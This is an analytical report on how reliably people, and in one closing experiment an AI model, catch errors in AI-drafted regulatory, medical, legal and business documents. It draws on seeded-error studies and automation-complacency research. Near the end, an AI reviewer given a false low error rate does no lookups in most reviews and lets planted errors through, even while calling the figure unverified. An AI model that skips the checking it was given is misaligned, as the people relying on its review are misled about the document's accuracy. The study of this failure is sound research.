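Independent timings of regulatory drafting are hard to find. The closest peer-reviewed evidence concerns doctors' notes about their patients. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that counted both the time to produce AI notes and the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing them.

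On average, AI reduced documentation time, with an effect of −0.72 (95% confidence interval −0.99 to −0.45). The studies measured time in different ways, so this figure is presumably in standard deviations. Converting it to a percentage would require knowing how much the times varied. Tools designed for medical notes saved more time than general GPT models.

This supports the idea that a draft can save time even after review, but it's a poor guide to how much. Results varied greatly between studies, and their pattern suggests that small studies with disappointing findings may have gone unpublished, which would make the average too favorable. And a doctor checking a note has just seen the patient, while a regulatory writer may be checking a summary of animal studies that someone else ran years ago.

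### What regulators require

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI that produces information or data about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company would define the question its model answers, judge how much harm a wrong answer could do, and test the model as rigorously as the risk requires.

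Eser and colleagues cite this guidance when discussing the risks of AI writing, but the FDA explicitly excluded AI used for "drafting/writing a regulatory submission," as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The guidance covers a company that uses AI to predict whether a drug is toxic, but not one that uses AI only to turn finished tables into paragraphs.

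The condition makes it unclear whether the exclusion covers some drafting. AutoIND went beyond wording a result when it assigned a no observed adverse effect level that no study supported. If nobody had caught the error and it had influenced the dose in a trial, the drafting would have affected patient safety. Read literally, the exclusion could depend on whether the reviewer caught the mistake, which a company can't know in advance. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure.

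The FDA does not appear to have finalized the guidance. In June 2026, the agency's drug center still called it a draft on the page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The overview of AI resources that the FDA (2026) updated on November 16 still refers drug developers to that page. Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules.

Leadership changes at the FDA may have slowed its work on AI. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the agency had lost its chief AI officer, its acting chief information officer and its commissioner, Marty Makary. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft guidance lists as the drug center's contact, said it was unclear who was now leading the AI work.

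The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) directly addresses drafting for only some documents. It calls for close human supervision when companies use AI to draft, edit or translate product information, such as the official instructions for prescribing a drug. Companies need a quality review before submission to ensure that all AI text is "both factually and syntactically correct." The agency also holds companies responsible for ensuring that any AI models they use are fit for purpose.

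This standard addresses false statements more clearly than missing ones. The EMA warns that language models can produce incomplete text, but the review it describes only has to establish that the text is correct. A toxicology summary could leave out the dose formulation analysis and still pass that review if every sentence in it were true. The passage on product information also doesn't mention clinical study reports or the summaries that AutoIND drafts.

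In January 2026, the two agencies released ten joint principles for AI in drug development. The FDA (2026) described them as concerning AI that generates evidence about drugs, so they don't fill the gap on drafting. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), published in May, confirms that companies are using or exploring generative AI to draft submissions and answer regulators' questions. European regulators plan a coordinated roadmap for further AI guidance between 2026 and 2028.

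For now, companies mostly rely on the older rule that a person signs the application and the company is responsible for its contents. The rule applies equally to errors in AI and human drafts, but it doesn't specify how to check for them.

### Regulators' own AI drafts

Regulators have also started using AI to read and write documents. In May 2025, the FDA announced the results of its first pilot of AI-assisted scientific review. Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drug center, said tasks that once took three days now took minutes. This is one person's impression of unspecified tasks, and it is unclear whether the minutes included checking the output.

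The next month, the agency launched Elsa, a language model tool for staff. According to Bilodeau, its uses include writing and summarizing reports. RAPS's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* reports that officials soon claimed at an industry conference that Elsa could not make things up when used with document libraries. The claim is hard to believe, because even the best of the 35 models in the tests on supplied documents described earlier made up some answers.

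In July 2025, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One source said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Futurism quotes another employee who told CNN that having to stay vigilant wasted a lot of extra time. The Decoder reports that Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged to CNN that Elsa could hallucinate.

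These articles all draw on the same CNN interviews, so they don't independently confirm one another. A few employees can show that Elsa made serious errors, but not how often. But their complaint about time fits the equation for AI drafting. Someone who expects invented studies has to check every reference, so checking a summary that AI wrote in seconds may take an hour.

Elsa may have improved since then. The FDA has moved it from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini and released version 4.0 in May 2026. The agency has also been developing ways to measure accuracy. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) describes REN Bench, an automated system that checks language model outputs against FDA datasets. FDA's *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026) announces a talk by Stanford researcher Russ Altman about a benchmark his team built with the agency's generic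 drugs office.

These tests will be more useful if they count different kinds of error separately. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Performance in FDA Regulatory Science* tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on extracting information about antibiotics from regulatory material, and counted omissions and misclassifications separately from invented facts. A single accuracy score could hide that a model often leaves out side effects, even if it rarely invents anything. But even separate counts would describe only the model's output. Measuring how well the FDA's workflow performs would also require counting the errors left after a scientist has checked that output.

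In 2025, national regulators in Europe identified 61 possible uses for AI, including drafting and summarizing information. The EMA and its partners plan to share tested prompts for some of these uses. Sweden's medicines agency already offers regulators across the EU a generative AI tool, REGULUS, that processes documents and answers regulatory questions. The EMA's account of these tools does not include error rates, though its report lists accuracy and reliability among research priorities.

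If companies and regulators both use AI, an omission could pass through two drafts. Suppose a company's software leaves out the dose formulation analysis and its writer doesn't notice. If the regulator's software summarizes only the company's summary, it can't restore the missing analysis, and the scientist reading the result may have even less reason to ask about it. The analysis would still be somewhere in the thousands of pages of the original study report. Long AI drafts increase this risk, because a reviewer who receives a summary three to five times longer than usual has good reason to shorten it with AI.

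## Which errors reviewers catch and which they miss

Errors in AI drafts matter less if reviewers catch most of them, so researchers also need to measure what reviewers miss. They usually do this by putting errors into a draft on purpose. Because they know where each of these seeded errors is, they can count how many remain after the review.

How hard an error is to find depends partly on what the reviewer has to do to find it. The AI draft about the 400 jackets could contain four very different mistakes:

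| What the reviewer has to do | Example of the mistake | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice something odd in the text | The order is worth $20,000 in one paragraph and $2,000 in the next | Careful reading |
| Compare the draft with a source | The draft says 500 jackets, but the order notes say 400 | The order notes |
| Apply a rule | The draft says no signed writing is necessary because each jacket costs only $50 | Knowledge that the $500 threshold applies to the whole order |
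| Supply something absent | The draft leaves out the exception for specially made goods | A list of issues from outside the draft |

The same mistake can be harder for one reviewer to catch than for another. A lawyer who works on sales contracts every week would probably find the $50 argument odd as soon as she read it. A lawyer new to the field would have to look up the rule, and she would do that only if she already doubted the draft.

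### Figures from company reports

Beck and colleagues reported separate results for several kinds of mistake in their carbon dioxide experiment. Each participant checked ten supposedly AI-generated figures, each against a table from a company report. The researchers modeled the wrong figures on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

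People caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong cell, such as 2019 emissions in place of 2020 emissions. Catching either error requires looking at the table. A figure with two digits swapped appears nowhere in the table, but someone who only checks that a number is there will accept one from the wrong column.

Legal citations have the same problem. The Noland briefs, for example, cited a real but irrelevant case. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender said the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often produce reasonable-sounding text and cite cases that do not support the principle claimed. Other public defenders in the study said misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. These are impressions from interviews, but the gap is probably wider in law than the five points in the emissions experiment,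 because reading a case takes much longer than glancing at the next column.

Participants caught only 31% of the figures that broke the reporting rules. The rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company, were at the bottom of every screen, so participants could have checked them without looking anything up. Someone tossing a coin would have caught half of these errors. The 31% appears to come from a single table, so it is only a rough guide to how hard such errors are to catch.

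A table from BlackBerry led to the opposite mistake. Only 21% of participants accepted the AI's figure, which was correct. To see why, they had to know that companies can count the emissions from their electricity in two accepted ways. People who don't understand a rule evidently don't always defer to the AI, so a reviewer who doesn't understand it may wrongly change a correct draft.

Reviewers spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a correct one, so wrong figures did not slow them down.

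### Effort, early errors and attitudes

Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong figures than those who did not, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, time spent and other differences, accuracy was the same in both groups.

Beck and colleagues published the study in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. The abstract mentions the extra wrong figures people accepted but not the correct figures they stopped rejecting, so someone who read only the abstract would expect accuracy to have fallen.

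However, a lawyer who rejects a good citation loses some time finding another, whereas if she accepts a bad one, her client may lose the case. The requirement to supply a correction could therefore do harm in legal work even though it left the overall score unchanged.

The other changes to the task had no clear effect. The first three AI figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. By contrast, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that their 577 participants used AI less for making diagrams after seeing it make more errors early on. The two results are compatible, because a person can stop choosing a tool without getting better at finding its mistakes. Participants in the emissions experiment couldn't choose whether to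 get AI help, since every table came with an AI figure.

The bonus that did not help was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate 10% of participants, so the result is weak evidence about professionals with far more at stake.

Reviewers' attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than age or sex did. Skeptics caught more wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. The researchers measured these attitudes but did not change them, so the result does not show that warning reviewers about AI would make them more accurate. More than half of the participants did not take the attitude survey, and their results resembled those of participants who liked AI. A company that recruits reviewers without asking about their attitudes may therefore get mostly reviewers who trust AI.

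The researchers note that experts may behave differently from these online workers. Experts should at least do better on the rules. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without AI figures. Some of the tables were confusing, so people might have made many of the same mistakes unaided.

### Faulty replies to patients

Physicians missed more errors than the online workers did. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation by Biro and others, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts had faults. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four.

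Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four faulty drafts. Two contained false statements: a misspelled drug name and outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two lacked an urgent warning. One did not flag signs of a possible blood clot. The other gave general advice about stomach viruses to the family of a child who had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days. Only five of the 20 physicians caught this last error.

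According to epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians missed each fault, including the misspelled drug name, which might seem the easiest to notice. The online workers caught 82% of wrong digits, so the type of error can't fully explain how often people find it. The online workers' only job was to decide whether a figure was right, while the physicians were trying to answer patients. Someone trying to finish a message may read the draft to judge whether it is good enough to send.

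Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each fault, so at least four must have edited the draft and still left the fault in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would have been wrong in these cases.

Nineteen of the 20 physicians sent at least one faulty reply. In a survey afterwards, 90% still said the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% said they were safe to use.

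The simulation had no group of physicians who answered the messages without AI, so it can't show whether the drafts caused these mistakes. A physician writing her own reply would not have copied the misspelling or the old vaccination advice from a draft, but she might still have mistaken the child's condition for a stomach bug. The audio description study did include people who worked from scratch, and they were more likely to mention the baking powder than people whose AI draft left it out.

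People also leave facts out of documents they write themselves. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to compare 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models found at least one important discrepancy in every note, and in the larger of the two collections, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. No person confirmed these findings, so the models may have been too strict. Even so, it would be wrong to attribute every omission in a finished document to an AI draft.

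Doctors may also be more careful outside a simulation. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. A doctor who ignores a draft can't pass on its errors. But as drafts improve and doctors use more of them, they could come to behave as they do in the simulation.

### Omissions

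Omissions are common in AI drafts, not only in drug applications. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written medical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

*From Process to Evidence* argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the AI was meant to do, so reviewing the output can't be enough, even in principle. Its example is AI-assisted court filings that ignore controlling decisions from New York's Appellate Division, an omission that a judge there has called a major problem.

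The physician simulation suggests that this is too strong as a general rule. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the false statements. The comparison is weak because there were only two faults of each kind. But unlike the jacket company's lawyer with her order notes, the physicians had the information they needed in front of them. The patient message described the child's symptoms, so they could find the omission by reading the message carefully and considering what response it required.

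Reviewers miss many omissions even when they have the source at hand. In a study by Bedi and others, clinicians with the source document found 50.4% of the missing information. Fox and colleagues, who cite the study, consider this figure optimistic. In a study by Shen and others, 12 radiologists looking for missing words in reports found 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. A missing word is easier to find than a missing fact because it often leaves a broken sentence.

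An omission can also be hard to notice when the document mentions the missing fact elsewhere. Suppose a toxicology summary leaves a liver finding out of the results but refers to it in the conclusion. A reviewer who remembers the finding from the conclusion may assume that the results include it. Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers almost always missed this kind of omission. Nobody seems to have measured whether people miss it too.

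People who see only the draft cannot recover the facts it leaves out. In *Law or Flaw* (Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek, 2026), undergraduate criminal justice students answered questions about a court decision after reading either an excerpt from it or an AI summary. Students with the summary could not answer the questions fully and correctly because it lacked the detail of the original. A partner who reviews a memo based on AI case summaries without opening the cases could face the same problem.

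AI checkers do not yet catch omissions reliably. Fox and colleagues had models score pairs of medical notes that were identical except that one contained an error. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the flawed note the lower score about 95% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 55–68% of the time, depending on the instructions, when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The model used very little reasoning in this test, and newer models may do better. Fox works for Composo, which runs checks of this kind for customers, so the company had little to gain from a poor result.

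*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a similar pattern in research papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so some systems may have found more errors just because they flagged more passages.

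### Polished text

A well-written draft can make reviewers less critical. Atlassian, a workplace software company, tested this by asking 903 office workers to review a proposal for a self-help website that would reduce requests to a company's IT department. Some read rough notes, some read an AI-polished version, and some read the polished version labeled "Early Draft" with a request for feedback.

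The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It omitted any plan for getting employees to visit the website. It also measured success by website traffic, although the aim was to reduce requests to the IT department. A reviewer could find the second flaw by comparing the measure with the aim, since both were in the text.

People who read the polished version were 22% less likely to point out the missing plan than people who read the rough notes, and 15% less likely to point out the wrong measure. These are relative drops, and Atlassian does not give the underlying rates. For example, a 22% drop would lower the share of reviewers who pointed out the missing plan from 50% to 39%, or from 10% to about 8%.

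The reviewers of the polished version also spent 62% more time on it, but the extra time did not help them find the flaws. This suggests that a longer check is not necessarily a more careful one.

The label almost entirely removed the effect. The share of readers who thought the polished proposal was close to final was 37% without the label and 21% with it. But the group with the label was also explicitly asked for feedback, so it isn't clear whether the label or the request helped. A law firm could easily try both by having its drafting software mark every draft as unchecked and ask the reviewer what is wrong with it.

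Managers and people over 45 found about as many flaws in the polished version as in the rough one, while entry-level employees and those under 30 found far fewer in the polished version. This is encouraging for workflows in which a senior person signs. But familiarity with business proposals may explain the result. A manager who has read hundreds of them knows that a proposal needs a plan for attracting users, but might do no better than a junior employee on an unfamiliar subject.

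This was Atlassian's own study, and the company reports only percentage changes for most results. An AI model also decided which written answers counted as finding a flaw. The study compared polished text with rough text, so a human editor might have had the same effect. This hardly matters for law, because nearly every AI draft is polished.

### Radiologists

Radiologists have taken part in several studies of deliberately inserted errors, and they do well when their task is to look for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and others with 200 radiology reports. The errors included missing and added text, spelling mistakes, and confusion between left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of them, and a group of attending physicians and residents found 80.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4, now long out of date, found 82.7%.

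The fastest human reader averaged 25 seconds per report, so the readers were presumably checking the wording rather than examining the scans again. That way they could catch a contradiction, such as a report that describes a mass in the left kidney and then recommends surgery on the right one, but they would miss the error if the report had "right" throughout and the mass was on the left.

Radiologists also miss errors when a report contains many. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read reports with up to seven inserted errors, without knowing how many to expect. On reports with five to seven errors, they recorded an average of 4.2. They rarely raised false alarms, recording only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no inserted errors.

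The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. An invented finding may be harmless, such as a small cyst. A study that counts all planted errors equally can therefore overstate the danger of the errors reviewers miss, or understate it if they catch the harmless errors and miss the serious ones.

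These radiologists were looking for errors, whereas a radiologist using AI drafts would be trying to finish a report. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) studied a situation closer to that. Three radiologists reported on 20 chest scans, sometimes from a blank template and sometimes from a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts had one to three deliberately inserted errors. Another radiologist then counted the significant errors left in the signed reports. Unlike the physician simulation, this study included a comparison without AI, but three readers and 20 scans are far too few to show which types of error reviewers miss.

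### The missing study of lawyers

No published study appears to have tested how well practicing lawyers catch errors deliberately planted in AI drafts, and there may be none for regulatory writers or auditors either. *From Process to Evidence* says that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail but not how likely people are to catch the failures.

The closest legal studies did not test whether reviewers catch errors in AI drafts. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 lawyers and law students rated the correctness and language of documents labeled as the work of AI or a human. Their ratings can show whether the label affects their opinion, but not whether they can find a false holding. The Stanford trial did count the defects that reviewers found in debt cases, but the reviewers were law students, and the defects were in the court files, not an AI draft.

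*Who Checks the Citations?* tests how well AI models, rather than human reviewers, catch errors planted in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false. A lawyer who used it would have to investigate every warning. All five models struggled with the subtler errors, which public defenders also say are hard to spot.

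The same materials could be used with lawyers. The researchers based their error types on real court filings, which is important because a badly chosen set of seeded errors gives a misleading result. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) warns that researchers need to know which errors occur in practice, how often, and how visible they are. For this reason, participants in that study inspected 44 spreadsheets containing 97 mistakes that the spreadsheets' creators had made naturally.

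Lawyers now know to look for invented cases, so a test made up mostly of those would probably overstate how well they catch errors. A test limited to citations would also leave out the missing exception in the jacket draft, which contains no false citation.

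## Why checking weakens when drafts are usually right

A reviewer who finds an error in every second draft will read the next one with suspicion, but after fifty clean drafts she may only skim it. Psychologists studied this change long before language models existed, first in people supervising automatic systems and later in people searching for things that rarely appeared. Their results suggest that as drafts improve, reviewers may miss a larger share of the remaining errors, even if they miss fewer in total.

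### Automation complacency

Much of the early research used simulated flying. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer an aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed to deal with a fault, and people noticed far fewer of these failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. The problem largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job.

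In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The lawyer in Del Biaggio was in this position when he added AI quotations to a brief during recesses in another trial. By contrast, the radiologists who found 80–89% of planted errors had no task other than looking for errors.

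Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. This makes sense if the problem is attention. A partner with 30 years' experience can recognize a misused case, but not if she never opens it because she is preparing for a hearing. Practice with a reliable system could make complacency worse, since each correct result gives her another reason to focus on other work. The finding leaves open whether more specialized training would work.

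Parasuraman and Manzey also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and that it could affect teams as well as individuals. People failed to act because the system gave no warning, or they acted on its wrong advice. The lawyer with the jackets would make the first mistake if she never looked for an exception because the draft didn't mention one, and the second if she filed a document citing an invented case.

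Competing tasks should do less harm in document review than in flying if reviewers have time set aside for checking. A pilot who looks away from a gauge may miss a failure for good, but a lawyer can check a draft after the hearing. Reviewers lose this advantage when a brief arrives an hour before the deadline.

### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rarely present. Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in 2005. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people searching for rare targets usually detect a smaller share of them and also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they want stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up sooner when they see nothing.

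The effect can be large. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have had less practice recognizing the rare items, but Mitroff, one of the researchers, thinks they adjusted their search to how often each item appeared.

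If reviewers do the same, how often each type of error occurs matters as well as the overall error rate. A lawyer who corrects clumsy wording in every AI draft might still stop noticing invented cases as they become less common.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether something is there, can explain part of the effect. Suppose a lawyer has 1,000 citations from AI drafts and opens only the cases that seem suspicious. Her suspicion averages 0 for correct citations and 2 for wrong ones, and in each group it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Psychologists call the distance between the two averages d′ ("d prime"). Here d′ is 2, so she can tell wrong citations from correct ones fairly well but not perfectly.

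She opens a case when her suspicion passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more errors but also gives more false alarms, in which she opens a case and finds nothing wrong. If p is the share of citations that are wrong, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed error, the threshold with the lowest total cost is:

threshold = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p × F/M] / d′

When half of the citations are wrong and both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is 1, halfway between the averages. When only 2% are wrong, it rises to 2.95. A suspicious citation is then much more likely to be a correct one that looks odd, so she needs stronger evidence before it is worth opening.

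| Citations that are wrong | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 citations | False alarms per 1,000 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1.00 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 2% | Equal | 2.95 | 17% | 17 | 2 |
| 2% | 10 times | 1.79 | 58% | 8 | 36 |
| 2% | 49 times | 1.00 | 84% | 3 | 156 |

In the first two rows, the share of errors she catches falls from 84% to 17%, but the number she misses also falls, from 79 to 17, so the finished briefs contain fewer errors. The number missed doesn't fall steadily, though. If 30% of the citations were wrong, she would miss about 85, slightly more than when half were wrong, because her higher threshold would outweigh the smaller number of errors.

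Treating misses and false alarms as equally harmful is unrealistic in law. If opening a correctly cited case wastes 12 minutes and filing a wrong citation leads to 10 hours of later trouble, a miss wastes 50 times as much time as a false alarm. The lawyer should then be about as suspicious when 2% of the citations are wrong as she was when half of them were. She would open around 156 correctly cited cases unnecessarily, which would take about 31 hours, but she would catch 13 more errors than with the highest threshold and save about 134 hours of later trouble.

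People may not be able to adjust their threshold this way. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher's article in Scientific American, cites evidence that breast cancer screening misses 20–30% of cancers, and suggests that the rarity of cancer among the people screened may account for about half of the misses. It says people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this effect, so telling yourself that the target is important doesn't solve the problem.

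Giving up early also makes it harder to tell correct citations from wrong ones. If haste reduced the lawyer's d′ from 2 to 1.5, she would catch only about 3% of the errors at the best threshold for the 2% case, with misses and false alarms weighted equally. Some misses in laboratory searches are also hasty responses that people can fix if they are allowed to correct their last answer. A lawyer can likewise return to a citation before filing.

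### Recruiters and AI of different quality

In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether professionals put in less effort when they know their AI is more accurate. The study predates ChatGPT-style drafting tools, and its AI systems only recommended whether to interview a job applicant.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and select applicants based only on their mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so the right answers were known. Each recruiter had either no AI or one of three systems, which the instructions described as about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% accurate. The recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, learning after each whether they were right. They then judged another 32 without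 feedback.

The analysis left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. These are the results for the other 162 on the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between the recruiters:

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the recruiters | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| More than 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

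Recruiters with the 75% system took about 11 seconds longer than those with the 85% system, who spent about as long as recruiters without AI. The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, because the main change was that the weaker system made people work harder. They may have spent some of the extra time deciding whether to believe the system.

HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the 75% system outperformed those with the 85% system. But the difference in correct decisions was only one percentage point, and a gap that large would arise by chance about half the time (p ≈ 0.5). On a second measure, which also gave credit for being confident when right, the advantage of the 75% system had borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05–0.06).

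Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters with the 85% system would have done much better by accepting all its recommendations. They scored 74.4% because they overruled it too often when it was right. Even recruiters who knew their AI was almost always right lost about 14 points this way. More experienced recruiters gained less from this nearly perfect system than less experienced ones did, perhaps because they trusted their own judgment more.

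Collins also notes that the instructions described the 85% system as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes," and the 75% system as performing "well" with "some mistakes." This wording, as well as the accuracy figures, could have affected how hard people worked. Collins doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

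### Fact-checkers and confident AI

In the recruiter experiment, each person's AI had a single stated accuracy. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) gave people a separate probability for every item, which let them decide where to focus their effort.

Researchers paid 1,501 US adults, who were not professional fact-checkers, to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true. Participants could search online before answering, and they earned more for accurate answers.

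They spent the most time when the AI was unsure. They took about 40% less time when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when it gave it a 50% chance of being true.

A second stage, with 2,000 new participants, compared seeing the AI's estimate with not seeing it. With the estimate, people spent an average of 44.6 seconds on each statement instead of 48.3, and used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. Their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, so the estimate helped more than the reduced effort hurt.

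People also trusted the AI too little when it was confident. When it gave a probability below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have been right more often by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of the AI. For example, 16% of the statements that people in the first stage called definitely true were false. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people, who were right 62% of the time when the AI gave even odds.

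This is encouraging for reviewers who spend less time on reliable output, but AI drafts rarely come with a tested probability that each sentence is correct. In the Noland briefs, the invented quotations looked much like the genuine ones. A lawyer who wants to check only the doubtful parts has to guess which they are. She also can't leave the confident parts entirely to the AI, because she signs the whole document.

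Neither experiment can show whether checking declines over months. The recruiters worked for about an hour, and the typical person in the first fact-checking stage took 44 minutes. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 33 seconds per application in the first half of the scored task and about 28 in the second, with almost no change in accuracy. They may have become more efficient or more tired. Beck and colleagues found that three correct figures at the start did not make people worse at catching later errors, but three figures is a very short record compared with a year of good drafts.

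### The cost of trusting drafts too much

Lijo's model provides a way to estimate the harm from trusting drafts too much. In the model, a reviewer who knows the draft error rate q checks for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, where κ is the average time to find an error and q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. When the reviewer stops, a share q† of the documents still contains an error.

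Now suppose she believes the drafts are m times better than they are. She uses q/m in place of q, so her checking time falls by:

κ × ln m

Because each extra minute of checking finds a fixed share of the remaining errors, this cut multiplies the escaped errors by m. The share of documents with an error rises from q† to m × q†, an increase of (m − 1) × q†. Each added error costs c minutes later instead of R minutes for a repair, so it adds c − R minutes to the total. Since q† equals κ/(c − R), the cost of all the added errors comes to κ × (m − 1) minutes per document. Subtracting the checking time she saved gives the net loss:

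κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

With the same numbers as before, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if the reviewer misses it. If 10% of drafts have an error but she believes that only 1% do, she checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12 minutes. About 85 of every 1,000 finished documents then contain an error, instead of 8 or 9.

Her timesheet shows that she saves about 12 minutes per document, but this includes the time that repairs she never made would have taken. The extra errors lose almost 46 minutes per document, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If most of the time lost to errors falls on the client or opposing counsel, her firm may think she has become more productive.

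Overestimating the error rate does much less harm than underestimating it. If she believed the rate was ten times its true value, she would waste only about 7 minutes per document. It is therefore safer to overestimate the rate when it is uncertain.

The formula applies only when both the well-informed and the overtrusting reviewer still do some checking, which in this example requires a true error rate above 8.5%. If the rate were 5%, a reviewer who believed it was 0.5% would not check at all, and her loss would be about 16 minutes. The exact figures also depend on Lijo's search formula, but for any pattern of finding errors, overtrust in the model never makes a reviewer slower or reduces the number of escaped errors.

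### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested this prediction in October 2026 with an AI model as the reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted one-page briefs containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, all published after the models' training cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the drafts and could look up one figure at a time.

The plan included a test on mistakes Haiku made by itself, but Haiku made none in 140 briefs. Lijo therefore had to rely on drafts with one figure deliberately changed, for example by swapping digits or using a figure from the wrong period.

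Sonnet's instructions put the cost of each lookup at 3 minutes and the cost of an escaped error at 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. In the main test, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure. Sonnet reviewed the same 40 drafts with different information:

| What Lijo told Sonnet | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs with an escaped error |
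|---|---|---|
| 30% of drafts have an error (true) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% of drafts have an error (false) | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with a warning to treat the figure as unverified | 26 of 40 or more | 17.5% |

With the false figure, Sonnet saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft, based on the time values in its instructions, but lost 135 minutes per draft to the errors it missed. The warning barely helped. In 26 reviews, Sonnet described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing.

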